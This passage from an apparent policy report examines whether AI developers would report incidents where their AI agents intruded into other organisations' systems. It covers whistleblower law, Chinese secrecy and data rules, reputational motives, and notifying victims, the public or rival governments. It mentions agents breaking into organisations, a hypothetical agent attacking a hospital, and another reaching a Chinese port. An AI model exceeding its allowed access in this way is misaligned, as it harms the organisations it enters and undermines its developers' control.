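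Employees may press a company to report an emergency. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to raise safety concerns without retaliation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not protect someone who writes to a Chinese ministry, and an employee who sent technical files there could face prosecution. Staff pressure is therefore more likely to lead to a report to an American official or a leak to an American newspaper than a warning to the Chinese government.

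Chinese employees would face harsher constraints. China's secrecy and counter-espionage laws are broad enough to cover technical material that the authorities later decide is sensitive. Its Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer whose agent had attacked an American hospital would need that approval before giving its logs to the FBI, even to prove that the attack was an accident.

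Reputation gives some companies more reason to report than others. Anthropic and OpenAI market themselves partly on safety, and customers may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up. But a company may also worry that admitting a problem would reveal useful information to its competitors. That worry is strongest just after the company discovers the problem, when it knows least about the damage and a warning would help others most.

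### The public, a foreign victim and a rival government

A developer is most likely to report to the foreign organisation its agent harmed. The victim may find the intrusion anyway, and a warning lets its staff block the agent, change passwords and limit any damage the developer might have to pay for. Anthropic contacted the three organisations its models broke into, and OpenAI eventually wrote to Services Australia. Alibaba's report to Apache suggests that Chinese engineers share the habit of telling whoever can fix a problem. If the victim is in a rival state, an American developer would probably ask Washington first, and a Chinese one would probably have to ask Beijing. If lives were at risk, some companies might send a short warning without waiting for an answer.

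American developers would probably tell the public about most serious incidents eventually, but often weeks or months later, and sometimes only after a journalist had asked. The cryptography findings suggest that the delay can be long when officials also want secrecy. Chinese developers are less likely to go public. According to Han Kun Law, a Chinese law firm, China's rules generally bar publicising a software flaw before the product's maker has taken steps to fix it. Anyone who thinks it necessary to publish earlier must assess the flaw with the maker and report it to two ministries, which decide what to publish. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it also lets the government control the timing.

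Developers are least likely to report directly to a rival government. They would have no legal duty to do so, no obvious office to contact and good reason to fear their own government's reaction. If the US government had decided not to warn China, an American developer that warned China anyway would be defying the agency that could withdraw its products overnight.

The news might still reach Beijing if the developer warned the port directly. If the damage is serious enough, the port must tell the Chinese authorities within an hour, so the company would in effect have notified the Chinese government. The warning would help the port's engineers contain the agent, but it would do much less to convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, because a private company can say that it did not send the agent on purpose but can't speak for American intelligence agencies. Beijing would then probably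 ask Washington, which would have to answer even though it had hoped to say nothing.
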